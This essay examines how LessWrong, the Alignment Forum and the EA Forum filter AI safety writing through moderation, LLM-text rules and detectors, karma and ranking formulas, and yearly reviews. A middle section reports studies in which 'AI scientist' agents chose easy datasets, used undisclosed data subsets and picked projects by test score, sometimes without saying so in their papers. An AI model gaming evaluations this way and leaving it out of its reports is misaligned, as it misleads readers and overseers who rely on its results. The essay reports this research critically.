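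The EA Forum has since adopted the same automatic limits, partly because more new users were posting low-quality AI-generated content. Its moderators expected to adjust the thresholds for their own site.

### Whether the bar is too high

Some users think the Alignment Forum is so hard to get into that LessWrong is the real alignment forum. They are partly right, since LessWrong also carries the alignment posts that nobody has promoted to the Alignment Forum.

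In 2023 another user complained that middling but useful alignment posts often went unnoticed on LessWrong, and wanted a place for long, rough work separate from both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The user listed four posts they thought deserved more attention, but withdrew one after a reader who had voted on it replied that it was bad and that its author didn't understand the basic arguments. Complaints about overlooked posts are therefore an unreliable guide to how many good posts go unnoticed. But a third person said that the number of weak posts had made them skim more and read less by new authors. If many readers do this, a good post by an unknown author can get past the moderators and still go unread.

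One suggestion was to give the Alignment Forum a second section with a lower bar. Bloom was wary of splitting LessWrong in a similar way. The old site had separate areas called Main and Discussion, and he believed people had developed bad habits in using them. Moderators would also still have to decide what to allow in the less selective area.

An administrator wrote in 2023 that the team would probably change the Alignment Forum in the coming months. The team might rename the site, start a broader one that could stand on its own, or close the Forum and let someone else replace it. The administrator pointed out that the Forum began when nearly everyone in alignment had read the Sequences, LessWrong's core essays on rationality, and that the field had since grown much larger.

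None of these changes seems to have happened. In December 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure still listed the Alignment Forum among its projects, and the forum's FAQ still has its 2021 text. The introductory reading it recommends includes nothing on interpretability, though a member of the team agreed long ago to fix this. The membership figure could also be out of date, and the promise of a decision within three days may not reflect current review times. The LessWrong team, which runs both sites, rebuilt its moderation tools in 2025 to cope after new content more than tripled that year.

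### What the system does for precision and recall

The two sites work as successive filters. Take the hypothetical forum from earlier, with 50 good posts among 500 a month. Suppose LessWrong accepts 95% of the good posts and 20% of the rest. Members then promote 60% of the good posts that LessWrong accepted and 5% of the others:

| | Good posts | Other posts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
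| Submitted | 50 | 450 | 10% | 100% |
| On LessWrong | 47.5 | 90 | 35% | 95% |
| On the Alignment Forum | 28.5 | 4.5 | 86% | 57% |

People who read only the Alignment Forum miss 21.5 good posts, but 19 of those are still on LessWrong, where their authors can get comments and other researchers can link to them. The other 2.5 appear on neither site. The single strict filter in the earlier example had about the same precision but lost 25 good posts completely. The arrangement therefore suits busy specialists and still gives writers they don't have time to read a place to post. It is less useful to researchers who need the 19 posts on LessWrong, because they have to find them among 85.5 weaker ones.

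This fits the Alignment Forum team's aim that researchers should be able to trust that everything on the site will interest them, "even at the expense of some false negatives". But the percentages in the table are invented, and nobody seems to have published a measured false rejection rate for either site. Bloom wrote that others had caught some of his mistakes and that he had probably made more that nobody noticed, but he gave no rate.

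Researchers could use LessWrong's public list of rejected posts to estimate what share of them are good. They could draw 200 rejected posts at random, mix them with accepted ones, and ask specialists to judge them all without seeing the votes or the moderators' decisions. If the specialists thought 10 of the 200 rejected posts were good, the estimate would be only 5%, with a 95% interval of 2.4% to 9.0%, which would seem excellent.

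Even if only 5% of rejected posts are good, the site could be losing half its good posts. If moderators rejected 1,000 posts in a month, 50 of them would be good. If they accepted another 50 good posts, recall (the share of good posts that are accepted) would be 50%, or between 36% and 68% given the uncertainty in the sample. Yet anyone browsing the rejected list would find 19 bad posts for every good one, and would probably conclude that the moderators were doing a fine job.

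## Rules for machine-written submissions

Moderators used to be able to judge a newcomer's post partly by how well it was written, because people who took the effort to write clearly, use correct terminology and structure a post sensibly had usually thought about their subject too. A large language model (LLM) can now produce writing with all these qualities in a minute, even when the idea is weak.

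Suppose 10% of newcomers' posts are good, and that 90% of the good ones and 20% of the others are well written. Out of 1,000 posts, 90 good ones and 180 others are well written, so a well-written post has a 33% chance of being good. Then the weaker authors start using chatbots, and 90% of their posts are well written too. Now 90 good posts and 810 others are well written, and the chance falls to 10%, the same as for a post picked at random. Moderators can no longer use good prose as a sign of a good post, so they have to assess the argument, which takes much longer.

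### What newcomers now submit

Raemon, a moderator at Lightcone Infrastructure, wrote that LLMs let large numbers of people submit work without checking whether it is true or relevant. Occasional good posts don't solve this, because moderators need work that is reliably true and quick to assess. He expected that if LessWrong accepted unimproved LLM text, staff would spend extra time every day on posts they would almost always reject.

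Some of these newcomers probably come because a chatbot referred them. Raemon described people arriving every day who believed they had discovered something profound in a conversation with an AI. One reader then tried several chatbots and got answers that named LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

The more polished machine-learning write-ups that came later are harder to judge. One moderator guessed that the writers were sincerely trying to enter the field and that their code had possibly run as described. But after altering a model's internals, they tested it with simple questions whose answers didn't mean anything. Most of the writers had already finished the work when they arrived and had little interest in starting again.

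Another user pointed out that such authors can need very different help. Someone who correctly repeats an experiment that academics did three years ago needs a summary of the field, while someone who pastes a list of numbers from a model into ChatGPT and asks how it feels about them needs a few computer science courses. When a chatbot has written both posts, a moderator may have to read far into them to tell the two authors apart.

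The Effective Altruism Forum has the same problem. A daily reader complained of 15 to 20 posts a day, mostly with long, vague titles and many from new accounts. The reader wanted to give newcomers a chance, but found that a long, complicated post from a new account with no upvotes was usually machine-written. Another user skimmed the reader's examples and saw no reason to discourage such posts.

### How the rules changed

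In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the essayist Gwern suggested that LessWrong require a human to improve any AI text before posting it, unless the author was presenting it as a sample of AI writing. LessWrong had adopted a similar rule by March 2025. Established users had to add significant value to what the model produced, vouch for all of it, and leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. They also had to avoid "the stereotypical writing style of an AI assistant". As a rough guide, they were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. They could put unedited output in a labelled, collapsible section if the post made sense without it.

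LessWrong also wrote rules for AI agents, and they still apply. An agent normally needs a human collaborator who puts real effort into the post and vouches for it. It may post alone if it has information that isn't widely known and a "thought-through belief" that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

Moderators can recognise a chatbot's style, but they can't see how long an author spent editing. The team says that the style rule became a ban in practice, and that it enforced the ban fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. Authors could also easily evade the rule by telling the model to write differently. In comments on the 2025 policy, a moderator said machine text had become much harder to recognise in the previous month or two.

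LessWrong replaced this rule in 2026. Authors must now put LLM output in a block that names the model. They don't need a block for facts or arguments they found with an LLM's help and wrote up themselves, unless they borrow its wording. A model may suggest changes to a few scattered sentences, but if it rewrites several in a row or adds paragraphs, the result counts as LLM output. Software scores the text outside the blocks, and the site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. The team extended this check from newcomers to established users and said it would also lower the threshold, so that more posts would fail.

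At first, the blocks differed from ordinary text mainly in font, and several readers couldn't see where a block ended or thought it covered only the first line. Someone who read the site through a feed reader saw no marking at all.

The EA Forum (2026) first asked authors to disclose LLM writing at the top of a post. Some people who had used an LLM only for research, or not at all, added needless disclosures. Others posted low-effort machine text and claimed in the disclosure that they had substantially edited and endorsed it. On 3 July 2026 the forum switched to automatic labels. Pangram, a commercial detector, scores each post, and the site labels the post as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or leaves it unlabeled. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI writing would get no label.

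| | LessWrong, 2025 | LessWrong, 2026 | EA Forum, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May established users post LLM text? | If they add significant value and vouch for it | Inside labelled blocks | Yes |
| Who identifies it? | Mainly moderators | Authors, with a detector as a check | A detector |
| What happens to unmarked LLM text? | Moderators may reject it | Automatic rejection above a threshold | The site labels it |
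| What about facts found with an LLM? | Authors must verify them | They need no block if the author writes them up | They need no label, but moderators discourage unchecked ones |

EA Forum authors can see their post's label before publishing by saving a draft, and can ask moderators to change it. The preview lets a human writer catch a wrong label early, but it also lets someone with a machine-written post keep rewording it until the label disappears.

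### Whether a post is testimony

LessWrong's 2026 policy drew on an essay by the user TsviBT (2025), *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. TsviBT argues that readers want access to the thinking behind a post as well as its words. Someone who makes a claim in public stakes some of their reputation on it and should be ready to explain it. Over time, readers learn whom to trust on which subjects. They can't do this with machine text that someone posts as their own, even if every sentence is true.

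Suppose a post includes the sentence "I was surprised that the effect disappeared in the larger model." A reader might ask what effect the author had expected, and whether any runs were left out. An author who ran the experiment can answer, which helps the reader judge the result. If a chatbot added the sentence to make the paragraph flow, nobody was surprised, and the author may be unable to answer.

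Questions also help readers trace where a claim came from. In one of TsviBT's examples, Carol says that Alice is a liar and Bob says that Alice is a cheat, but both are relying on Eve. Someone who questions Carol and Bob learns that there is only one witness. LLM text tends to repeat a vague consensus without saying who established it, so three posts recommending a method may look like independent support when all three rely on the same preprint.

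TsviBT sees no good reason to post machine-written text. If it makes surprising claims, authors who haven't investigated them shouldn't publish them, and those who have could write something better themselves. If it contains nothing surprising, there's little point in posting it. It's doubtful that everyone who has checked a result carefully could write something better, because some people write poorly or have to work in a second language. TsviBT would prefer the author's own rough version, since a reader may be able to work out what it means. A moderator with a long queue probably won't make that effort, though a collaborator might.

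LessWrong's moderators adopted the narrower position that LLM text isn't the testimony of the person who posts it. They don't say whether it can ever be testimony. They worry that an author asked why they are so confident in a claim will reread it and find that they aren't. LLM editing can cause this too, because models add qualifiers and swap words in ways that change the meaning.

The argument is weaker when readers can check a claim without the author. One critic imagined a future model writing a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify proofs, and then translating it into ordinary prose. Readers could trust the theorem without trusting anyone's account of it. Few alignment posts can be checked this way. A write-up of an experiment leaves out many small decisions, and readers usually have to ask whoever made them.

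### Objections to the rules

Some users think forums should judge posts by their content and leave the rest to voters. The EA Forum's moderators replied that many machine-written posts look worth reading but turn out, on a closer look, to contain few or no ideas. If 20 people each spend five minutes finding this out, a post that took its author one minute has used 100 minutes of readers' time. Voters also don't always catch these posts. Raemon reported seeing some with about 20 karma that he considered obvious LLM slop.

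A label may also discourage people from doing good work. One LessWrong user asked why anyone would spend weeks guiding an AI agent through alignment research if the post would be grouped with careless chatbot output. The user suggested a credit system in which established members could post such work until they abused the privilege. A moderator replied that authors were free to use LLMs for the research, and that an expert could verify the results and write them up. That is reasonable for someone who enjoys writing and has time for it, but an EA Forum user whose job took more than 60 hours a week said the choice was often between developing an idea with a chatbot and not posting it at all.

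Even experienced authors find the boundary hard to draw. Neel Nanda often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his writing, and edits the result. He thought the new rule would require him to label several popular posts, and objected that readers would take the label to mean "this is LLM slop which you should ignore". Moderators told him that the posts were fine and that lightly edited transcription didn't need a label. Critics saw this as evidence that the rule really depended on whether a moderator thought a post sounded like an LLM.

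Another user wrote two-thirds of a long series with the same method and at first couldn't see that the result was any worse than their normal writing. After rereading the cleaned-up transcripts, the user called them "basically useless", blamed mostly the dictation's lack of detail, and started rewriting everything by hand. Nanda may be better at this, but the case suggests that authors can't always tell when they have edited enough.

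### How often detectors accuse human writers

The reliability of automatic enforcement depends on the detector's accuracy and on the share of posts that are machine-written. Suppose a detector catches 95% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If newcomers submit 300 posts, 200 of them machine-written, it flags on average 190 of those and 1 of the 100 human posts, so almost every flag is right. If established users submit 500 posts, only 10 of them machine-written, it flags on average 9.5 machine-written posts and 4.9 human ones, so about a third of the flagged posts are human-written.

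Lowering the rejection threshold catches more machine text but also more human text. Suppose that with a lower threshold the detector catches 98% of machine-written posts but wrongly flags 3% of human ones:

| Posts | Threshold | Machine-written posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags on human writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Original | 190 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Newcomers | Lower | 196 | 3 | 1.5% |
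| Established users | Original | 9.5 | 4.9 | 34% |
| Established users | Lower | 9.8 | 14.7 | 60% |

For established users, the lower threshold catches an extra 0.3 machine-written posts and wrongly flags about 10 more human ones. A site would do better to use a higher threshold for these users, or to have a person check their flagged posts before rejecting any. To keep wrong flags to 5% of all flags while still catching 95% of machine text, the detector could flag only about 1 human post in 1,000.

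The EA Forum's moderators had used Pangram internally to decide which posts needed a disclosure. They call it "remarkably accurate" but gave no error rates. It's also hard to judge a detector from moderators' experience with it, because nobody notices when a moderator and the software make the same mistake. A critic of LessWrong's policy cited a 2025 test in which another detector, GPTZero, gave long human-written essays an average 14.75% chance of being machine-written. This average doesn't show the false-alarm rate, because a detector could produce it while flagging none of the essays or while flagging about one in seven with near certainty.

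A forum could estimate its detector's false-alarm rate by running the detector on posts from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If the detector flagged none of 1,000 old posts, the 95% interval for the rate would be 0% to 0.37%. At 0.37%, about 16% of the flags on the hypothetical established users would still be wrong. This estimate could still be too low, because people who read a lot of chatbot prose may have started to write like it. To measure how much machine text the detector misses, the forum would need fresh samples from current models, including some that people had tried to disguise.

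A mistaken label on the EA Forum does less harm than a mistaken rejection on LessWrong, since readers can still open a labeled post. But some people said they wouldn't read posts with heavy LLM writing, so the author may lose much of the audience.

### When a machine does the research

A detector evaluates only wording. One EA Forum commenter objected that one author can accept an AI's mistaken findings and report them in their own words, while another checks every finding and lets an AI draft the text. The detector would flag only the second author. Researchers have begun to test the quality of the research itself.

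Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a research task and produce a finished paper. They invented a task so that the underlying models couldn't have seen it in training. The systems had to develop a method for classifying rows of coloured shapes by a hidden rule.

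First, the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets on which to test their methods. They were given only a meaningless name for each dataset and the best previous score on it. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its picks from the easiest fifth of the datasets. When the researchers hid the previous scores, that share fell to 18%, about what random choice would give. A reader of the resulting paper would see only the four chosen datasets and an apparently strong result.

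Next, the researchers checked whether the systems used the test data during training. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method that hadn't trained on the test data should score no more than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five of 20 runs, with three perfect scores. In those runs it had used only part of the dataset or made up an easier one, rather than training on the test data, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory barely exceeded the limit once, also after using a subset that its paper didn't disclose.

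The most serious problem was how the systems chose which results to report. Machine-learning researchers normally train a method on one set of data, compare versions on a second, the validation set, and use the test set once at the end. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished projects to choose from, then swapped the test scores so that the project with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that project before the swap, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%. This resembles the card-game team reporting only its 12% result, except that software can produce and discard many more versions.

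Kasirzadeh (2025) conflated two of these findings in a short talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*. She said that the systems peek at test data during training, but the paper reports that neither did. The systems instead used test scores to choose between finished projects, which also inflates results but needs a different remedy.

Both systems ran on models that are now old. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for spreadsheet-like tables can handle. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments on each question. The original authors then graded its paper as conference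 reviewers would.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering well. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and wrote code to reproduce their results. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' judgement was much worse. The agent studying personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of the same weaknesses, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The resulting papers were honest but didn't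 answer the question, and one reviewer found the paper he read so heavily hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw similar failures. But they tested only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably, a possible bias they disclose. One of three papers by The AI Scientist v2 did score above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues give little weight to such successes, because developers can submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

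Reviewers need more than the finished paper to check machine-run research. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to look for their four kinds of flaw in a set of projects, half of which had the flaw. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the code and the logs of every step. They recommend that journals and conferences require both the code and the logs.

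Forums could ask for the same logs and code, but this checker would be a poor basis for automatic rejection. With that material, it caught 78% of flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a given flaw, it would correctly flag 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the other 900. A moderator could use a flag to decide which part of the log to read first or what to ask the author.

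## Votes, comments and yearly reviews

Once a post has passed the moderators and any detector, its visibility depends mainly on readers' votes. LessWrong asks people to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of, which is different from asking whether a post is correct. A reader can reasonably upvote an argument they think fails in an interesting way, or ignore a sound experiment that confirms what they already knew.

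### How votes add up

Readers can cast an ordinary vote or, by holding down the button, a strong one. Both carry more weight when the voter has more karma. A guide by jimrandomh and others gives the values, including these:

| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
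| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Voting power rises much more slowly than karma. A strong vote from someone with 100,000 karma counts for only about twice as much as one from someone with 1,000. Even so, two people with 25,000 karma can give a post 20 points with strong votes, as many as 20 newcomers can with ordinary ones. Readers can tell these two cases apart by hovering over the score to see how many people voted. The site deliberately doesn't show how many of the votes were downvotes.

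LessWrong weights votes so that people who have earned the community's trust have more influence than new accounts. The EA Forum uses a similar scale. In a poll there, one user defended it, saying that people with high karma usually have good taste in posts, and rejected the objection that it encourages groupthink. A more specific problem for AI safety research is that karma covers every subject. Someone who earned 25,000 karma with essays on rationality has a 10-point vote on an interpretability experiment, while a specialist with 20 karma has a 2-point vote.

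The Alignment Forum has a separate karma score, which gives readers a rough idea of what alignment researchers thought of a post. On LessWrong, Alignment Forum posts show this score next to an omega symbol, in addition to their LessWrong score. A vote from someone with Alignment Forum voting rights changes both scores, even if they vote on LessWrong, while anyone else's vote changes only the LessWrong score. The Alignment Forum score comes from far fewer people, and a couple of strong votes can move it a lot.

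In 2022 LessWrong also began letting readers vote separately on whether they agree with a comment. The EA Forum adopted the feature, and agreement votes there don't affect karma or the order of comments. An author whose comment scores +30 in karma and −12 in agreement can see that readers valued the argument even though most of them rejected it. People still seem to worry that readers will mix the two up. One EA Forum user about to criticise a post asked others to go easy on the downvotes but "disagree vote away". LessWrong introduced agreement votes only for comments, so a post's karma can still reflect a good deal of agreement.

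### How the front page ranks posts

LessWrong took its ranking formula from Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. A member of the team gives the general form in *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*:

score = karma / (age + *b*)^*a*

The constant *b* keeps brand-new posts from getting enormous scores, and *a* controls how fast older posts sink. On Hacker News, *b* was 2 and *a* was 1.8, with age in hours, according to *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013). Hacker News also subtracted one vote, raised the remainder to the power 0.8, and applied penalties, including a severe one for "controversial" stories with more than 40 comments. LessWrong may use different constants, so an example with Hacker News's values only roughly shows how LessWrong's front page behaves.

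Take a four-hour-old post with 20 karma and a day-old post with 100:

20 / (4 + 2)^1.8 = 0.79

100 / (24 + 2)^1.8 = 0.28

The newer post ranks higher than the day-old post with a fifth of the karma. The day-old post would need about 280 karma to match the newer post's score, and a week-old post would need more than 8,000. A post needs about 3.5 times the karma to stay above a given score for roughly twice as long.

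This is a disadvantage for research that takes days to evaluate. A specialist who spends the weekend checking a post's proof and upvotes the post on Monday affects its ranking much less than someone who upvoted it on Friday because they liked the title. A LessWrong team member has acknowledged that a post's initial attention depends heavily on its title and opening paragraphs, and was sad about this but had no better system to offer. An overclaim in the title therefore helps a post most in its first hours, when votes have the most effect. Good posts with dull openings can still spread by word of mouth, but this takes longer.

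The forums also adjust scores by topic. By default, LessWrong boosts posts on rationality and on understanding the world. It introduced the boost when AI posts seemed likely to crowd out everything else. The EA Forum lowers the ranking of posts about the effective altruism community. It used to subtract 25 karma from them, which halved a score of 50 but reduced a score of 200 by only an eighth. As typical scores rose, the penalty had less effect, so the forum switched to a percentage. Users on both sites can change these settings, and a specialist who wants more AI safety research probably should.

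LessWrong's team eventually decided that the formula gave too much weight to new posts. In *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*, they argued that the most important posts for a new reader were very unlikely to be from the past week or two. They kept the formula for half the list and filled the other half with personalized recommendations from an outside company's software.

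The early recommendations had a click rate 20–30% higher than the control group's, but this came from showing people the most clickbait-like posts. The team then required half of the recommendations to be more than a year old, and only 20% to be less than 30 days old. Fewer people clicked, but the team thought the change was obviously right. With these settings, about a quarter of the whole list was over a year old.

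### What karma measures

Votes didn't help the team with its clickbait problem, because people didn't vote often and voted on clickbait-like posts at least as much as on others. This is one team's observation about its own site, without published figures, but it's a reason to doubt that karma mainly reflects quality.

Karma also depends on how many people feel able to judge a post. In 2022 the ten highest-scoring posts on the EA Forum were all about the effective altruism community, though such posts received less than a third of all karma that year. Two of the forum's staff explained that nearly every reader has an opinion about the community, while few can assess a paper on, say, randomised trials. Since most votes are upvotes, a post that more people vote on usually gets more karma. It then stays on the front page longer and collects more votes.

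A commenter pointed out that, if all votes have equal weight, a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes gets the same score as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes. Readers therefore can't tell from the score whether a post divided a large audience or pleased nearly everyone in a small one, though the second post is almost certainly the better choice for a specialist in its subject.

Another user defended karma on the grounds that readers want to know which posts are interesting and accessible, and high scores are a fairly good guide to that. In this user's view, highly rated posts are usually good, but many good posts have low scores because they are too technical or because few people saw them. That seems plausible for essays on general subjects. For technical claims, it is doubtful that highly rated posts are usually good, because an accessible post with a subtle mistake can please hundreds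 of readers who can't spot it.

As a forum gains readers, new posts get more votes than equally good old ones did. *Sort forum posts by* suggests adjusting each score for how active the forum was in the month of publication, because a list of the EA Forum's highest-karma posts will otherwise lean heavily towards the current year. The time of day can matter too. One LessWrong user thought that a post published at 10 p.m. would often get more attention if its author waited until morning.

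Nobody seems to have compared karma on the Alignment Forum with citations or with blind ratings by experts. The closest analysis, *Karma Police*, compares karma on the EA Forum with scores from that forum's Decade Review, in which users looked back at older posts and scored them from −9 to +9. It took the top 150 posts in the Review and the top 371 by karma, adjusted for the forum's growth, and found a correlation of 0.47 between the two rankings.

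Over half of the 150 posts weren't in the karma list. The author gave each of them an arbitrary karma rank of 1,000, so the correlation depends partly on that choice. The overlap is easier to interpret. Someone who had read all 371 posts in the karma list would have missed more than half of the Review's top 150, and fewer than one in five of the posts they read would have been among those 150.

The Review is also an imperfect standard. Voters had too many posts to read, and the author suspects that they undervalued work that was enormously useful to a small group. Many voters had presumably already voted on the same posts, and a post's original karma may have helped them remember it. Both effects would make the two rankings more alike than independent judgements would be. The author calls the analysis mediocre and thinks karma earns a passing grade, but missing half of the important work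 on a subject isn't good enough for a reader who needs to find all of it.

### Comments as review

Unlike a vote, a comment can explain what is wrong with a post. The "hot mess" paper changed some of its wording after critics objected on LessWrong. On a smaller scale, a reader checked a calculation in *Karma Police*.

The author had used Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with uncertain quantities, to estimate how much money better ranking might save. For the amount that an article by a non-expert might save a funder, the author entered a 90% range of 0 to $30 million. A commenter noticed that Squiggle treats a range starting at zero as a normal distribution, which gave this input an average of $15 million and a 5% chance of being negative, though the author had meant zero to be the minimum. When the commenter tried a more suitable range, about half of the simulated outcomes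 were close to zero.

The author replied, "You're right and I will change." The commenter also asked Squiggle's developers to make the software report an error in such cases, which could prevent others from making the same mistake. But the code in the post still contains the original range.

Both people in the exchange also missed a larger discrepancy. The post's explanation of the model gives a 0.1% to 1% chance that a non-expert will write a valuable article in time to change a decision, while the code uses 1% to 10%. The commenter quoted the lower figures and asked where they came from, but neither person mentioned that the code used numbers ten times as high. Even a reader skilled enough to find one error may not check every line, so a correction in the comments doesn't show that the rest of the post is sound.

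Many alignment posts don't get even this much checking. One LessWrong user divided reviewing into two parts, judging whether the work is important and examining its methods. The user thought that academic reviewers generally did both, while forum discussions had plenty about importance and not much about methods.

One experienced researcher, who expected a formal forum review to have the same weakness, wrote technical reviews in comments but thought they were of little value to anyone except the post's author. They were replies to particular people whose views the researcher already knew. A review for the general public might take ten times as much work, because it would have to make sense to readers with very different backgrounds and the researcher would want to hold it to a higher standard. For papers, the researcher usually sent comments to the authors privately. The authors may then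 fix their mistakes, but other readers never find out what the researcher thought.

Someone else replied that a reviewer can be useful without being a better thinker than the author, as long as the reviewer makes different mistakes. The researcher accepted the point but still didn't expect forum reviewers to catch much. Both could be right, since a reviewer who knows no machine learning will make different mistakes from the author but won't be able to follow the experiment.

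The order of comments makes late corrections easy to miss. Readers tend to look only at the highest-scoring comments, so the early ones keep collecting votes. A critic who spends a week rerunning an experiment arrives after most readers have left. One user suggested ranking comments by how many upvotes they get per view, with a correction for comments that few people have seen:

score = (upvotes + *a*) / (page views since the comment appeared + *b*)

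A comment's score is (upvotes + *a*) / (views + *b*), where *a* / *b* is the average number of upvotes per view. Suppose *a* is 5 and *b* is 100. An early comment with 40 upvotes from 1,000 views scores 45/1,100, or 4.1%. A late one with 6 upvotes from 50 views scores 11/150, or 7.3%, so it ranks higher. Ordinary sorting would put the early comment far ahead. The constants keep a comment with one view and one upvote from getting a perfect score.

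The problem has been worse on LessWrong's oldest posts. These date from before the site had threaded replies, so their comments appeared in chronological order. A comment explaining that a famous study had failed to replicate could be at the bottom. When a reader complained, a member of the LessWrong team welcomed the idea of changing the order. Another user suggested having a language model pick out comments that update the post and putting those first. This would show readers the corrections while keeping the old conversation in order.

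### The yearly LessWrong review

Front-page votes come mostly in the first few days. LessWrong's yearly review asks users which posts still seem valuable much later. In late 2024, for example, users reviewed posts from 2023, which were then between about one and two years old. The process has three steps:

1. Users nominate posts that they think deserve another look.
2. Anyone can write a review. Reviewers may check a post's argument, describe how they have used it, or explain what has changed since it appeared.
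3. Users vote on the nominated posts. In the early years, the vote also helped decide which essays went into a printed book.

The delay before a yearly review gives reviewers evidence that nobody had at first. A 2023 post reported that certain odd strings of text made language models behave strangely. By the time of the review, researchers understood the cause. The software that splits text into pieces had created some pieces that hardly ever appeared in the training data, so the model had learned more or less random responses to them. The reviewer could explain this and add that the problem had mostly or entirely disappeared in newer models.

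With hindsight, reviewers could also see which ideas other people had built on. One researcher reviewed his own team's paper on AI control (getting useful work from AI systems even if they are trying to cause harm) and listed later research at Anthropic and elsewhere that had extended it. A critic thought that control research in general did little to reduce the risk of extinction, because the hard part would be getting early advanced AI to work out how to align its successors. The later research shows that the paper was influential, but doesn't settle whether the critic is right.

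Some authors used the review to reassess their own posts. One stood by his sceptical post about interpretability but now thought some of its claims were wrong, because newer techniques had made him more optimistic. Another thought their post's content held up but regretted its careless wording, which many readers had predictably misunderstood. A third said their older post on how to do research had been useful when it appeared, but they wouldn't actively recommend it any more because the community had changed.

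Many of the reviews are by the posts' own authors or their colleagues. Some reviewers disclose this, and one describes themselves as "extremely biased". An author usually knows more than anyone else about what became of a project, but is badly placed to judge whether it mattered. Other reviews give too little detail to help. One reviewer was sure that a post contained something important but hadn't had much success in explaining what. Nominations can be odd as well. One researcher, whose list of textbooks for self-study had been nominated, didn't understand why anyone thought it belonged in the review.

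Votes in the yearly review have mixed quality with other considerations. In the 2019 review of posts from 2018, one voter strongly opposed an essay they considered merely mediocre, mainly because of what they knew about the author and the message that honouring the essay would send to vulnerable people on the site. An organiser saw nothing wrong with this under the rules, which asked for a single overall judgement. If the rules had told people to judge only the reasoning while the result still influenced the book, strategic voters would have gained an advantage over honest voters who followed the rules. The organiser wanted the next review to separate truth, usefulness and effects on reputation.

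If a mistake isn't found until the yearly review, other researchers may already have built on the post, and a funder may have acted on it. One of the organisers suggested that detailed checks are probably most useful soon after publication, while judgements of a post's overall importance benefit from a delay of about two years. The review is much better suited to judging importance than to finding mistakes. It also can't do much for neglected work, because somebody has to remember a post to nominate it.

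### Attempts to review alignment research

Alignment researchers have tried to add something closer to peer review. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret set out to review existing posts to get a better idea of what peer review for alignment would look like, but such reviews didn't become routine. LessWrong's team later called for reviews of alignment posts, also to find out how a proper review should work, and explained that many people in the field still wanted more of a review process.

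The team had been considering a review of the whole field since the early LessWrong reviews, but the main difficulty was finding suitable judges. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI argued that Alignment Forum users represented only one approach to AI safety. By this researcher's count, the Forum's regulars included two people from the Center and one each from OpenAI and DeepMind, although all three had sizeable safety teams. Each side tended to see little value in the other's work, so letting one rate the other would be a bit like having biologists decide which physics papers to publish.

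Another user replied that people should be free to recommend work by their own standards, and that a review wouldn't create a new danger because newcomers can already read mistaken opinions on the internet. The researcher answered that a formal ranking carries more authority than a comment and reaches many more people. Newcomers would absorb the view of the field behind it before they knew enough to question it, and in the researcher's experience people rarely change their basic outlook afterwards. This is a good argument against a single ranked list but a weaker one against written reviews, which readers can compare with one another.

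The organiser of the discussion was already wary of rankings and suggested a survey with open questions instead, with the results shown in random order and any prizes delayed by a decade or more. Another proposal was to give each major research group a fixed number of votes. This would have included people who dislike arguing online, but it would have hidden individual opinions behind those of their employers.

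Experienced researchers raised a more practical objection to the later call. They doubted that reviewing old posts was worth their time, and some expected reviewers to just repeat familiar arguments about whether the work under review was worth doing. One had already spent about six months in total debating such disagreements. The organiser wasn't sure that detailed reviews were a good use of their time either. But he thought it was self-defeating to complain about confused posts while assuming that no review could improve on them, since the people complaining could presumably see the confusion.

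Volunteer reviewing is likely to remain irregular because a good technical review takes a lot of work from someone whose own research is also valuable, and the reviewer gets little for it beyond some karma. One person in the discussion was considering a properly funded journal that would pay for careful reviews.

### Digests and annual surveys

Most readers can't keep up with new posts, so they rely on someone else to choose for them. LessWrong's moderators pick about three posts a week that they consider especially well written, insightful or important, and email these Curated posts to subscribers. In January 2025 the list had more than 30,000 subscribers, and typically over half of them opened each email.

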